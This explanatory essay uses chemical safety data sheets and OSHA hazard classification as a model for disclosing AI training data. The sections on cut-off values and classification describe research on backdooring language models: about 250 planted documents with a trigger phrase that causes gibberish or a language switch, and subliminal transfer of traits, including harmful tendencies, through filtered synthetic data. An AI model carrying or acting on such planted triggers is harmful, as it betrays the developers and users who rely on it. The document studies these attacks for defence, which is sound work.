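# Product Safety Documentation as a Model for Disclosing AI Training Data

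## Chemical safety sheets, product certificates and AI training data

A safety data sheet (SDS) is a document in 16 standard sections that the supplier of a hazardous chemical gives to the businesses that buy it. The sheet identifies the product, its dangers and its hazardous ingredients, and gives instructions for storage, handling and first aid. In the United States it was called a material safety data sheet (MSDS) until 2012. Makers of consumer goods work under different rules, which rely on package warnings, safety standards, tests and certificates.

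AI models come with no documentation this well established. The model behind a chatbot learns from a training corpus, which is all the text, images, code or other data that its developer feeds into it. Researchers have proposed standard forms for describing this data, such as the datasheet for a dataset, and the European Union and California now require developers to publish summaries of it. Chemical regulation is a natural precedent to consider because its regulators have worked for four decades on a similar problem, in which the maker of a product knows, or can find out, what is in it, but most of the people who use it can't.

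### The Hazard Communication Standard

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety agency, issued the Hazard Communication Standard because workers and their employers often did not know what hazards the workers faced. The rule made data sheets a general legal requirement. A 1972 survey by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research body, had estimated that about 25 million American workers, one in four, were potentially in contact with one or more of nearly 8,000 hazards. OSHA heard 19 days of testimony on the problem. Its *Hazard Communication* (1983), the notice that issued the rule, quotes Daniel Teitelbaum, a physician, who said that most of his patients did not know what they worked with and that some could give only a trade name. Joan Parker, of a New York worker-safety group, described people who came to such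 groups' libraries for help but could not name a substance to look up.

The statistics were weaker than the testimony. A trade association of chemical makers objected that the survey was ten years old, and OSHA could reply only that no better data existed. The agency also counted more than 174,000 illnesses in 1977 and 1978 that chemicals had most likely caused, and thought the official figures included only a small share of the actual cases. It admitted that the rule rested mainly on practical experience and policy recommendations, not on scientific studies.

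OSHA turned to disclosure because it could never set limits for all of the hundreds of thousands of products on the market, as it had for a few very toxic substances such as benzene and lead. Fung, Graham and Weil's *Disclosing Chemical Hazards to Reduce Workplace Health and Safety Risks* (2016) traces the politics that followed. The Carter administration proposed a broad rule in January 1981, and OSHA withdrew it within a month, after Ronald Reagan took office. Unions then took their campaign for a "right to know" to the states. By 1983 about twelve states and six local governments had their own rules, all different, and manufacturers that sold across state lines came to support a single federal rule. OSHA published it on 25 November 1983.

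Master Chemical, a manufacturer, still opposed a mandate. It told the Detroit hearing that customers were already demanding hazard information, and that a mandate would take away the competitive advantage good suppliers had earned by providing it. OSHA replied that aerospace companies bought chemicals in large volumes and still found it slow and burdensome to get hazard information under a voluntary system. Market pressure was therefore unlikely to help a much smaller buyer, such as a paint shop, very much.

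At first the rule covered only manufacturing, which accounted for 32% of employment in 1978 and 62% of the reported illnesses that OSHA attributed to chemicals. Court rulings in 1985 and 1987 extended it to every industry where workers might meet hazardous chemicals. By 2004 it covered over 30 million workers and about 650,000 products, according to OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), a review of the rule's first twenty years.

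That review explains why the standard has three parts. The label on the container is the most immediate source of information, and OSHA deliberately kept it short because communication research suggested that people are less likely to read a label with more text. Under the current rule, it carries the product's name, a signal word ("danger" or "warning"), a standard statement of each hazard, pictograms, precautions and the supplier's contact details. The data sheet is a more detailed reference used mainly by safety engineers, industrial hygienists, doctors and nurses, and much of it is too technical for anyone else. Training connects the label and the data sheet. Employers must teach workers which hazards are present, how to detect a release, how to protect themselves and where to find out more. OSHA calls the three parts interdependent. Critics are right that workers can't understand the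 data sheets, but the sheets were never meant to inform workers on their own.

Under OSHA's standard, the company that makes or imports a chemical must first gather and review the available evidence on its dangers, then compare that evidence with fixed criteria to decide which classes of hazard apply and how severe they are. The company does not have to run new tests, but it must consider how customers will use the product. OSHA's *Inspection Procedures for the Hazard Communication Standard (HCS 2024)* (2026) gives the example of a hair-smoothing product that gave off formaldehyde when salons used it as intended; the manufacturer must warn of the formaldehyde. Likewise, a petrol producer must warn of carbon monoxide, which forms only when an engine burns the fuel.

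The sheet then moves down the supply chain with the goods, and each firm adds only what it is best placed to know. The manufacturer sends the sheet with or before the first shipment, the distributor passes it on, and the employer keeps it where workers can reach it on every shift. A company that blends purchased chemicals may base its own sheet on its suppliers' sheets, unless it knows, or with reasonable diligence should know, that one of them is wrong.

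The same division of labour explains the distinction between hazard and risk, on which the whole system depends. A hazard is the harm a chemical can do, and risk is how likely that harm is, given how the chemical is used and how much of it reaches people. A drum of acid is equally corrosive in a locked store and on a workbench, but it is more likely to injure someone on the workbench. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the United Nations' training institute, states that classification considers only a chemical's intrinsic properties, so it covers hazard and not risk. The supplier cannot know how well a customer's workshop is ventilated, but the employer can, so the employer manages risk through training, equipment and safer substitutes.

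### The sixteen sections

The current US contents of each section come from OSHA's *Safety Data Sheets (Mandatory)*, an appendix to the standard.

| No. | Heading | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identification | Product name, recommended uses, supplier, emergency number |
| 2 | Hazard identification | Classification, signal word, warnings, symbols |
| 3 | Composition/information on ingredients | Names, identifying numbers and concentrations of hazardous ingredients |
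| 4 | First-aid measures | Symptoms, and treatment by route of exposure |
| 5 | Fire-fighting measures | Extinguishers, fire hazards, protective equipment |
| 6 | Accidental release measures | Containment and clean-up of spills |
| 7 | Handling and storage | Precautions, incompatible materials |
| 8 | Exposure controls/personal protection | Exposure limits, ventilation, gloves, respirators |
| 9 | Physical and chemical properties | Boiling point, flash point, pH, solubility and so on |
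| 10 | Stability and reactivity | Dangerous reactions, conditions to avoid |
| 11 | Toxicological information | Health effects and the data behind them |
| 12 | Ecological information | Toxicity to wildlife, persistence |
| 13 | Disposal considerations | Safe disposal of waste and packaging |
| 14 | Transport information | UN number, hazard class for shipping |
| 15 | Regulatory information | Other rules that apply to the product |
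| 16 | Other information | Date of preparation or last revision |

Sections 12 to 15 are optional in the United States because OSHA has no jurisdiction over their subjects. European rules require all sixteen sections, and Ireland's Health and Safety Authority advises businesses to check for them when a sheet arrives. A supplier with nothing to report under a subheading must say so rather than leave it blank.

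Only section 3 of a safety data sheet concerns ingredients. For a mixture, it covers only those ingredients that are health hazards and that either exceed a cut-off value (the concentration above which the supplier must declare them) or pose a health risk below it. Most of the other sections concern what the product can do to people and what to do about it. "An ingredients list for AI" would therefore be closer to a food label than to a safety data sheet.

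The order of the headings took a long time to settle. In 1983 OSHA allowed any format, largely because companies that already issued sheets did not want to redo them. As fire departments, local planners and others came to depend on the sheets, the differing formats became a nuisance. The International Labour Organization recommended a 16-section format in 1990, and a committee of the American chemical industry developed a matching one, which became a voluntary national standard in 1993. The standard put the information workers and emergency crews need at the front and the technical data further back.

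In 1992, the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for one worldwide system for classifying and labelling chemicals, including data sheets. Under different national rules, the same liquid could be classed as flammable in one country and not in another, and an exporter might need a separate label and sheet for each. A UN committee adopted the resulting Globally Harmonized System (GHS) in December 2002. It kept the American industry's sixteen data sheet headings almost unchanged, swapping two so that hazards come before ingredients. The GHS is binding only where governments write it into national law, and it is still not in operation in more than 120 countries.

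The United States made the sixteen headings and their order compulsory in 2012, 29 years after the first rule. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard*, a brief on the revision, describes the information in the sheets as largely the same as before, but in a consistent format. A 2024 US revision mainly follows the seventh edition of the UN system, while ChemRadar's *Breaking! The 11th Revised Edition of the UN GHS Officially Released* (2025) reports that the UN is already on its eleventh. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026) postponed the deadlines by four months because the agency had not finished its guidance in time. Suppliers of mixtures have until November 2027 to comply, and the employers who buy from them have until May 2028.

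### Workplace documents and consumer goods

Safety data sheets are workplace documents, though people often speak of them as if they came with everything in a shop. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates household goods, and OSHA has explained in a letter that the law bars it from regulating what another federal agency already covers.

The Federal Hazardous Substances Act of 1960 requires hazardous household chemicals, such as drain cleaner, to carry a label with a signal word, the principal hazard, precautions, any necessary first-aid instructions, and the name of each component that contributes substantially to the hazard. For many other goods, the Consumer Product Safety Commission sets a safety standard, such as a limit on lead in toys, and the maker or importer must certify that the product meets it. A laboratory independent of the maker must also test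 children's products. The certificate identifies the product, the rules it meets, the responsible company, and the place and date of testing. It doesn't list ingredients, and parents don't need such a list if the standard is sound and the testing is done honestly.

The same product can fall under either system, depending on how people use it. The workplace rule exempts a consumer product only if the employer can show that workers use it as its maker intended, and for no longer and no more often than a consumer would. OSHA (2005) applied this to a company whose employees worked with shop-bought paints, thinners and adhesives, and concluded that they were entitled to the full hazard information if the job routinely exposed them to hazardous chemicals. An office worker who occasionally wipes down a desk is not entitled to it.

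The UN system makes a similar split. It expects data sheets, labels and training in workplaces but mainly labels for consumers. Risk plays no part in classification, but governments may consider the likelihood of harm when they decide what a consumer label must include.

Disclosures about AI training data would also have both kinds of reader. A hospital software company that builds on another firm's model is somewhat like the employer, because it has engineers who could use a long technical account of the training data and users of its own to protect. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe is more like the shopper. A certificate might serve that person better than sixteen sections of detail, but it requires a standard for the product to meet, and a standard for training data is much harder to write than a limit on lead.

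### How developers build a training corpus

Most large corpora start with the public web, and a great many start with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation founded in 2007 by the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz. It runs a program that copies web pages, and it posts the results for anyone to download free. It publishes a new crawl every month or so, usually of more than two billion pages. Each crawl covers only part of the web, because the program favours sites that many other sites link to and skips pages whose owners have blocked it through robots.txt, a small file of instructions for such programs. Stefan Baack's *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (2024) examined 47 language models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 30 had used data from Common Crawl. Image models depend on it too. LAION-5B, a well-known image dataset, contains nearly six billion links to captioned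 pictures found in Common Crawl's pages.

A raw crawl is mostly menus, advertisements, spam and repetition, so developers next discard most of it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes this process for OpenAI's GPT-3. The developers began with 41 monthly crawls, or 45 terabytes of compressed text. They trained a small program to tell carefully chosen writing from ordinary web text, favoured pages that resembled the chosen writing, and removed near-copies. About 570 gigabytes remained, just over 1% of the original. Other developers filter by simple rules. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, who built a widely used corpus called C4 from a single crawl in 2019, dropped every page with a word from a public list of obscenities and every page with a curly bracket, which usually indicates computer code. Crude rules like these greatly affect what a model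 learns, and a list of sources would not reveal them.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is hard to do thoroughly. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) that a 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in C4, even though the dataset's makers had already removed duplicates. Models trained on a more thoroughly deduplicated version reproduced memorised text about ten times less often, which matters for privacy and copyright as much as for quality.

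The GPT-3 team then added two collections of books, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and English Wikipedia. They also repeated some sources more often than others during training. Common Crawl supplied about 82% of the text in the corpus but only 60% of the text used in training. Wikipedia was well under 1% of the corpus but 3% of the training text, because it was repeated more than three times. A chemist can report an ingredient's concentration as one number, but a source of training data has at least two, its share of the corpus and its share of the text used in training, which can differ by a factor of five.

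Since then developers have added material that nobody can find by searching the web. They license archives from publishers, as OpenAI did with the Associated Press in 2023. Some train on users' conversations with their products unless the user opts out. They also use synthetic data, meaning text that another model has written. Its provenance (the record of where data came from, who made it, on what terms and with what changes) is difficult to establish because the text depends partly on whatever the other model learned from.

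The last type of training data is the fine-tuning set, a much smaller collection that turns a text predictor into an assistant. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's attempts. About 13,000 prompts were enough for the first round. That is tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of words taken from the web, but it changed the model's behaviour more visibly than an equally small part of the web crawl could have. A disclosure rule that covered only the largest sources would leave this data out.

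### Why developers came to publish less

The GPT-3 paper was fairly open by later standards, though it described its two book collections only as "internet-based books corpora" and did not list the books. In February 2023 Meta published a table of the training data sources for its first LLaMA model, with the share of each. A month later OpenAI released GPT-4 with a technical report that gave no details of how the company had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. When Meta released Llama 2 that July, it described the corpus as a new mix of publicly available data and did not publish a table of sources.

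Competition is a believable reason for a company to say less about its training data. Rival laboratories use similar model designs, so choosing and cleaning data well is one way to pull ahead. The risk of lawsuits is another incentive to disclose less. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement, and their complaint relied on the LLaMA paper, which had named a collection that contained pirated books. Meta did not cite lawsuits as its reason for saying less about Llama 2, so it is an inference that they influenced the decision.

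Chemical makers face nearly the opposite incentive from AI developers. An American supplier who leaves a danger off a safety sheet risks a "failure to warn" suit, and OSHA notes that such suits affect how long and complex the sheets are. Fung, Graham and Weil include fear of liability for hiding dangers among the reasons that chemical disclosure improved over time. An AI developer who names a source, however, may give the source's owner evidence for a lawsuit. The chemical trade has no counterpart to that owner, because nobody upstream objects to being listed.

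Any regime for documenting training data has to settle some questions that chemical regulators settled slowly and with a lot of argument. The first is what counts as hazardous. A laboratory can measure a solvent's flash point, but there is no such measurement for a collection of pirated novels or a forum full of bad medical advice. Regulators must also decide whether developers should list every website, the biggest ones, or only those that carry some hazard, and whether to report each source as a share of the corpus or of what the model saw in training. They must decide what developers may keep secret, as they did for chemical suppliers, who can withhold an ingredient's name but not its effects. Someone may need to check the disclosures, though even in the chemical trade the maker classifies its own product and no official approves the sheet before it goes out. Finally, rules are needed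 for who corrects the document when somebody finds a mistake, and what happens to a model that has already learned from the data.

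## Deciding what counts as a hazard in a dataset

Chemical classification begins with a fixed list of the ways a substance can do harm. The US list has 17 classes of physical hazard, such as explosives and flammable liquids, and 10 classes of health hazard, such as acute toxicity, skin corrosion and cancer. Each class has written criteria for deciding whether a substance belongs in it and how severe the hazard is, which is graded by category.

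Some criteria are plain measurements. A liquid counts as flammable if its flash point, the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite, is 93°C or lower. Category 1, the most severe, requires a flash point below 23°C and a boiling point no higher than 35°C, while a flammable liquid with a flash point above 60°C is in Category 4. Acute toxicity by mouth is measured by the dose expected to kill half of a group of test animals. A substance is in Category 1 if that dose is 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, and in Category 4 if it is between 300 and 2,000.

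Classifying a chemical as a carcinogen takes more judgement. It goes into Category 1A if human studies show that it causes cancer, 1B if the evidence comes mainly from animal studies, and Category 2 if the evidence only raises a suspicion. OSHA tells classifiers to weigh positive and negative results together, although one sound study with a clear positive result may be enough. Experts agree on the harm they are looking for even when they disagree about the strength of the evidence.

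### The rules for mixtures

Most chemical products are mixtures, many of them unique to one company, and OSHA acknowledged in its 2004 review that companies test mixtures less often than single substances. The standard therefore sets an order of preference. If the maker has test results for the whole mixture, it uses those. If not, it may reason from test results for a similar product, such as another batch from the same process. It estimates the hazard from the ingredients only when neither is available. For cancer, inherited mutations and harm to reproduction, however, the maker normally starts with the ingredients, because a test of the diluted product could easily miss a rare or slow effect.

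For acute toxicity, the estimate from ingredients is a weighted sum:

100 / T = C₁/T₁ + C₂/T₂ + …

Here T is the lethal dose of the mixture, and each ingredient has a concentration C, in per cent, and its own lethal dose. For example, a product might be 90% water and 10% a poison with a lethal dose of 100 mg/kg. The water adds nothing to the sum, so the right-hand side is 10/100, or 0.1, and the lethal dose of the mixture is 1,000 mg/kg. The pure poison belongs in Category 3 and the diluted product in the milder Category 4.

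For cancer and other long-term effects, the maker uses a cut-off, typically 1%, or 0.1% for carcinogens. A cleaning fluid with 0.2% of a known carcinogen counts as a carcinogen, but one with 0.05% does not unless the maker has evidence that the ingredient is dangerous at that level. Impurities above the cut-off count too, according to Oregon OSHA's *1910.1200 Hazard Communication* (2024), which compares the rule's old and new wording.

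OSHA calls this approach to mixtures conservative because, in most situations, the maker must assume that a mixture has the same effects as its hazardous ingredients. That assumption is cautious for poisons but much less so for ingredients that react with each other, as an accident at the Napp Technologies chemical plant in Lodi, New Jersey, showed.

On 21 April 1995 the plant was blending sodium hydrosulfite, aluminium powder, potassium carbonate and benzaldehyde to make an agent for recovering gold. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency, it was doing the job under contract for Technic, which owned the product. Water got into the blender and the powder began to react, slowly at first. According to an OSHA bulletin, the reaction intensified because such a large mass of powder conducted heat poorly. When noxious gases escaped, the company relied on the data sheet for the finished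 blend in deciding to empty the blender. The blender exploded during the unloading, and five workers died.

The company planned its emergency response using only the data sheets, which contradicted each other. The sheet for one ingredient recommended that firefighters use large amounts of water, the sheet for another advised against using any, and the sheet for the finished product recommended a water spray. Water can work well on a fire in one ingredient but be disastrous once that ingredient is in a blender with something that reacts with water. A cut-off value, which determines whether an ingredient is too dilute to mention, would not have helped, because the problem was how the ingredients behaved together.

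Besides the sheets, EPA (1997) blamed poor hazard analysis, procedures, training and equipment, and inadequate communication between Napp and its customer. A separate federal rule on dangerous processes did not cover sodium hydrosulfite. A later EPA document on the accident notes that OSHA had included reactive chemicals only if they scored 3 or 4 on a standard scale of reactivity, and sodium hydrosulfite scored 2. AIHA's *CSB Urges EPA, OSHA to Close Regulatory Gap in Explosion Report* (2023) reports that the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates such accidents, was still asking EPA and OSHA to regulate reactive hazards more fully 28 years after the accident.

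### Six candidate classes for data

Training data has no official list of hazard classes, but developers work with informal ones. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a recent language model, describes filters for near-duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and mentions plans for filters aimed at individual harms. Lawsuits and research suggest a somewhat longer list. The table lists six candidate classes and distinguishes the harm of holding or sharing the data from the harm that comes through a model trained on it.

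| Candidate class | Harm in holding or sharing the data | Harm through the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal images | Possession is a crime in many countries, and each copy wrongs the person shown | An image model may produce similar material |
| Personal data | Storage may be unlawful, and a leak exposes people | The model may repeat private details |
| Infringing copies | Making the copy may break the law | The model may reproduce protected work |
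| Dangerous technical knowledge | Usually little, since much of it comes from ordinary journals | The model may help someone who could not have used the journals alone |
| Planted text | Usually none | The model may misbehave when a user enters a particular phrase |
| Bias | Often none in any single document | The model may treat groups of people unfairly |

The middle column applies even if the developer never trains a model. For example, researchers found links to child abuse images in LAION-5B, and those images were illegal whether or not a model had learned from them. Planted text is close to the opposite case, because it can sit on a disk for years without hurting anybody, much like the hair-smoothing product that gives off formaldehyde only in use. Someone who downloads a dataset needs to know about both kinds of harm, while a chatbot user, who never receives the dataset, mostly needs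 to know about the harm that reaches them through the model.

The chemical definition of a hazard fits some of these classes badly, because a novel has no intrinsic property that makes it infringing. Whether a developer may lawfully use the text can depend on whether the developer licensed it or took it from a pirate site. Similarly, a medical record reads the same whether the patient agreed to share it or somebody leaked it. Anyone classifying copyrighted or personal data therefore has to check where it came from. Bias fits badly for a different reason, which is that it belongs to the whole collection. A corpus in which nearly every nurse is a woman may be skewed even though each page is accurate, so nobody could list the bias as an ingredient.

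### Cut-off values and the 250-document result

A cut-off value is attractive partly because it would make documentation much shorter. Suppose a developer applied the strict 0.1% limit to a corpus of 15 trillion tokens (words and word fragments), roughly the amount Meta reported using for its Llama 3 models in 2024. The developer could leave off the sheet any source of hazardous material smaller than 15 billion tokens, which is enough text to fill more than 100,000 novels.

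Planted text can do damage in far smaller amounts. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of a corpus or a fixed number of documents. Earlier work had assumed a percentage, which would make large models safer because it would be hard to plant 0.1% of a huge corpus.

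The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model processed 260 billion tokens. They also trained versions of the two smallest sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each corpus and repeated every combination three times, which made 72 models in all. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise.

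The team measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the phrase. Perplexity is a score that rises as text becomes less predictable, and an increase of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down. The attack did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 for every model size by the end of training. The 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The 0.1% cut-off is more than 600 times the second figure.

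The number of planted documents again mattered much more than their share of the data when the team continued training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model, this time to make it switch from English to German. The same was true when the team fine-tuned a finished chat model on a small set of examples.

The result does not prove that 250 documents would compromise today's largest models. The biggest corpus in the experiment was less than a fiftieth of the size of a 15-trillion-token one, and the team chose gibberish, a crude behaviour, partly because it is easy to measure. Training on more clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching effect. Even so, 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000003% of the larger corpus. If the attack needed a hundred times as many documents there, their share of the corpus would still be hundreds of times below the cut-off.

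The concentration cut-off works for chemicals because people are exposed to only a limited amount of a product. When a painter breathes in or spills some paint, the concentration of solvent in the tin is a fair guide to the dose. A model, however, trains on its whole corpus. Adding clean text does not reduce the amount of planted text it learns from, so the dose depends on the number of planted documents rather than their concentration.

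The chemical rules make an exception for an ingredient that is dangerous below their cut-off, but the exception depends on the maker knowing that the ingredient is there and what it does. An attacker who plants text in a dataset has good reason to hide it from the developer. Lowering the cut-off would not solve the problem either, because a cut-off low enough to catch 420,000 tokens would cover any source about as long as three or four novels. A developer would then have to assess an enormous number of harmless websites to find the harmful one.

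The other classes need different thresholds. For illegal images, the only sensible limit is zero. For memorised personal data, the number of times a passage is repeated is more useful to a developer than its share of the corpus. A percentage may be reasonable for bias, since the concern is the balance between different kinds of text.

### Whether harm can be read off the content

Any list of hazardous ingredients assumes that someone can recognise a dangerous ingredient by looking at it. There is good evidence that this works for technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from a corpus before training, then checked what the models had failed to learn. They tested a fairly harmless stand-in for the knowledge a bioweapons maker would need.

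The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list, which another language model had compiled from about 24,000 papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents passed this stage and needed no further review. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then sort the rest by meaning. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

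The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered. On the harder version of the biology test, in which the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. They also resisted retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered subject, more than ten times as much as models with the best existing safeguards could withstand.

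The keyword list was imprecise. In the last stage of training, it alone would have excluded 9.36% of documents, but the classifier cleared nearly half of those. Together, they still removed about one document in twenty. Chemical regulators face a similar trade-off between missing hazards and giving readers too many warnings, but few chemical tests wrongly flag so much.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless page can stay in the corpus without its dangerous passages. According to *DETER* (2026), a paper on a related method, they found that filtering tokens gives a better balance between the capabilities a model loses and those it keeps, and that it becomes more effective as models grow. They also found that it tolerates labelling mistakes if the developer uses enough compute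 in training.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still answer dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer, as a search tool might provide. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering works much less well against toxic language or a willingness to help with harmful requests. They suspect that a model learns precise facts from a small set of documents but can pick up a tendency to behave in a certain way from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international panel, likewise finds that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites one case in which a filter did not work, and it lists as an open question whether a model can acquire dangerous abilities from text that passes a filter.

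It also matters who defines dangerous content. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that a filter can remove any subject its owner dislikes. Anyone who controls what is on the public web can also influence other companies' models. According to the paper, Western models censor themselves when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text. A chemical maker has no comparable freedom to define hazards, because properties such as flammability can be measured.

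Subliminal learning is a more basic challenge to classification by content. Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the experiment and reports a partial replication. The experimenters give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a love of pandas. They have it write something unrelated, such as lists of random numbers, and they delete anything that refers to the trait. Then they train a "student" model on the lists and ask it to name its favourite animal. A second student, trained on numbers from an ordinary model, serves as a control.

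In many cases the first student picks up the teacher's preference. The reproduction found this effect with animals and a larger one with politicians. One student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. A simple statistical test barely distinguished the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.50. The original experiments also transmitted a tendency towards harmful behaviour, which would matter much more than a favourite animal.

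The effect is inconsistent. Van der Weijden and colleagues saw almost none in one of the three models they tried, and students sometimes became less likely to name the teacher's animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) offer a stronger objection in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation because it leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect depended on the size of the add-on and vanished when they retrained the whole model. It usually weakened or disappeared if the hidden instructions used in testing differed from those used in training. One student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves about 50% of the time when the instructions matched and 13% of the time when the testers removed them, compared with a starting rate of 9%.

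If Nief and colleagues are right, subliminal learning is a small threat to the first and largest stage of training, which doesn't use LoRA. It matters more for fine-tuning on synthetic data, where LoRA is common. But other results make it hard to dismiss. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model paraphrase ordinary sentences. Students trained on the paraphrases became about 19 percentage points more likely to favour dolphins, and about 18 points more likely when the sentences contradicted that preference. Cloud and colleagues mostly failed to pass traits between different types of model, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites later work in which ordinary language transferred them.

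Developers could try to trace a trait back to the examples that caused it, without judging what those examples mean. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) tested three such methods on three models. The best of them worked well in some cases. When one model had a preference for dogs, the top-ranked 10% of tokens produced the whole effect, but when the same model had a preference for elephants, the ranking was much less reliable, and the researchers could not say why. A rival method performed better overall, but it needs several other versions of the teacher model for comparison. A developer who suspects an unknown attacker is unlikely to have them.

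### Two attempts at a classification

Researchers in Bristol started the Data Hazards project, which borrows openly from chemical safety. It offers a set of labels, each with a picture, a description, examples and suggested precautions. According to The Turing Way, an online handbook for data researchers, the project began with six labels, drawn from papers that a data ethics reading group had discussed, and had 11 by November 2023. One label is for high environmental cost, and its precautions include finding out whether the company that runs the computers buys renewable energy.

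*Using Data Hazards to support safe and ethical digital footprint research* (Di Cara, Zelenka and colleagues, 2023) describes three workshops where 15 researchers tried applying the labels to a project to predict people's mental health from their Twitter posts. The participants' main concerns were privacy, misuse, existing bias and the lack of any role for people with experience of mental illness. They also raised a harm that is not in the table above, the distress of workers who have to label posts about suicide and self-harm with little support.

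Fifteen volunteers and one example are enough to show that the labels can start a useful discussion, but not that two groups would give the same dataset the same labels, which is the point of classification in chemistry. The project has hazard classes but no evidence criteria, thresholds or severity categories. Its labels also apply to whole projects, not just their data, so "high environmental cost" depends on how much computing somebody decides to do, which is more a risk of use than a property of the dataset. Data Hazards gives the project's aims as a shared vocabulary and wider ethical reflection, and the project serves them reasonably well.

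*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes sorting biological data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. Level 0 covers the great majority of biological data and carries no restrictions. Level 1 covers data on the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 adds properties such as host range, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals. Level 3 covers data on how readily human viruses spread, how severe they are and how they escape immunity or treatment. Level 4 covers data on variants that are more dangerous than the natural forms.

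Researchers would face stricter controls at each level, with managed access at Level 1, proof of identity at Level 2, approval for each use at Level 3 and screening in advance at Level 4. The scientist planning to collect the data would classify it first, and a local committee would review the decision. An independent national board would write the rules and examine the most worrying cases. The scientist could appeal. The proposal covers only new data, since nobody can recall what is already public.

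More than 100 researchers have endorsed a framework for controlling some biological data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Science* published a version of it by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), *Biological data governance in an age of AI*. The restrictions would apply to an estimated 1% of biological data, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, the page for an interview with one of the researchers behind the framework.

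The levels have some experimental support. When the developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left out viral data, the models performed worse on tasks involving viruses. Some of the proposal's backers then fine-tuned Evo 2 on the missing sequences, and it improved at such tasks, which supports the idea that the data itself matters. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels depend on a close match between what the data contains and what the model can do. Some models already use a virus's genetic sequence to predict how well it will thrive, without the experimental measurements that the higher levels are meant to protect. If that becomes common, they say, the framework will need revision.

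The criteria are also less precise than a flash point. Each level covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research rules for using the same phrase, which they consider too vague for scientists to apply consistently. They expect the national board to replace it with lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until it does, the levels rank data by severity but lack objective tests that would let two people agree on a dataset's level.

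Speed is another concern. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that outbreak, when laboratories needed viral data immediately. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That answers much of the objection, although someone would still have to recognise the outbreak and lift the restrictions quickly.

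The biological levels are more precise than the Data Hazards labels mainly because they cover much less. Experts on viruses can say which measurements are worrying and why. A web-scraped corpus includes some virology, but also pirated novels, medical records and planted text, and no single group of experts understands all of those hazards.

### Labels for sources that need care

A label can be useful even if nobody can predict exactly what harm the data will do. OSHA treats untested mixtures in a similar way. If an ingredient is hazardous, the maker warns about the product without waiting for proof that the mixture is harmful. A data supplier could label a source as synthetic, open to edits by anyone, or containing a lot of virology, and the developer could then decide how carefully to check it.

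Research on subliminal learning gives this argument some support. Gisler and colleagues conclude that inspecting synthetic text is not enough, but that a developer might protect itself by recording which model wrote the text and testing that model for bad traits. A label with the model's name and version would make such a test possible, and no one would have to find a hidden preference in a list of numbers.

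Labels of this kind work best when they single out a small part of the corpus, as "written by another model" or "contains detailed data on human viruses" could. "Anyone can post here" would apply to a large share of the public web, and a developer could hardly give special attention to all of it. A source label is therefore weak protection against planted text, though it might still help an investigator afterwards by showing which sources were open to tampering.

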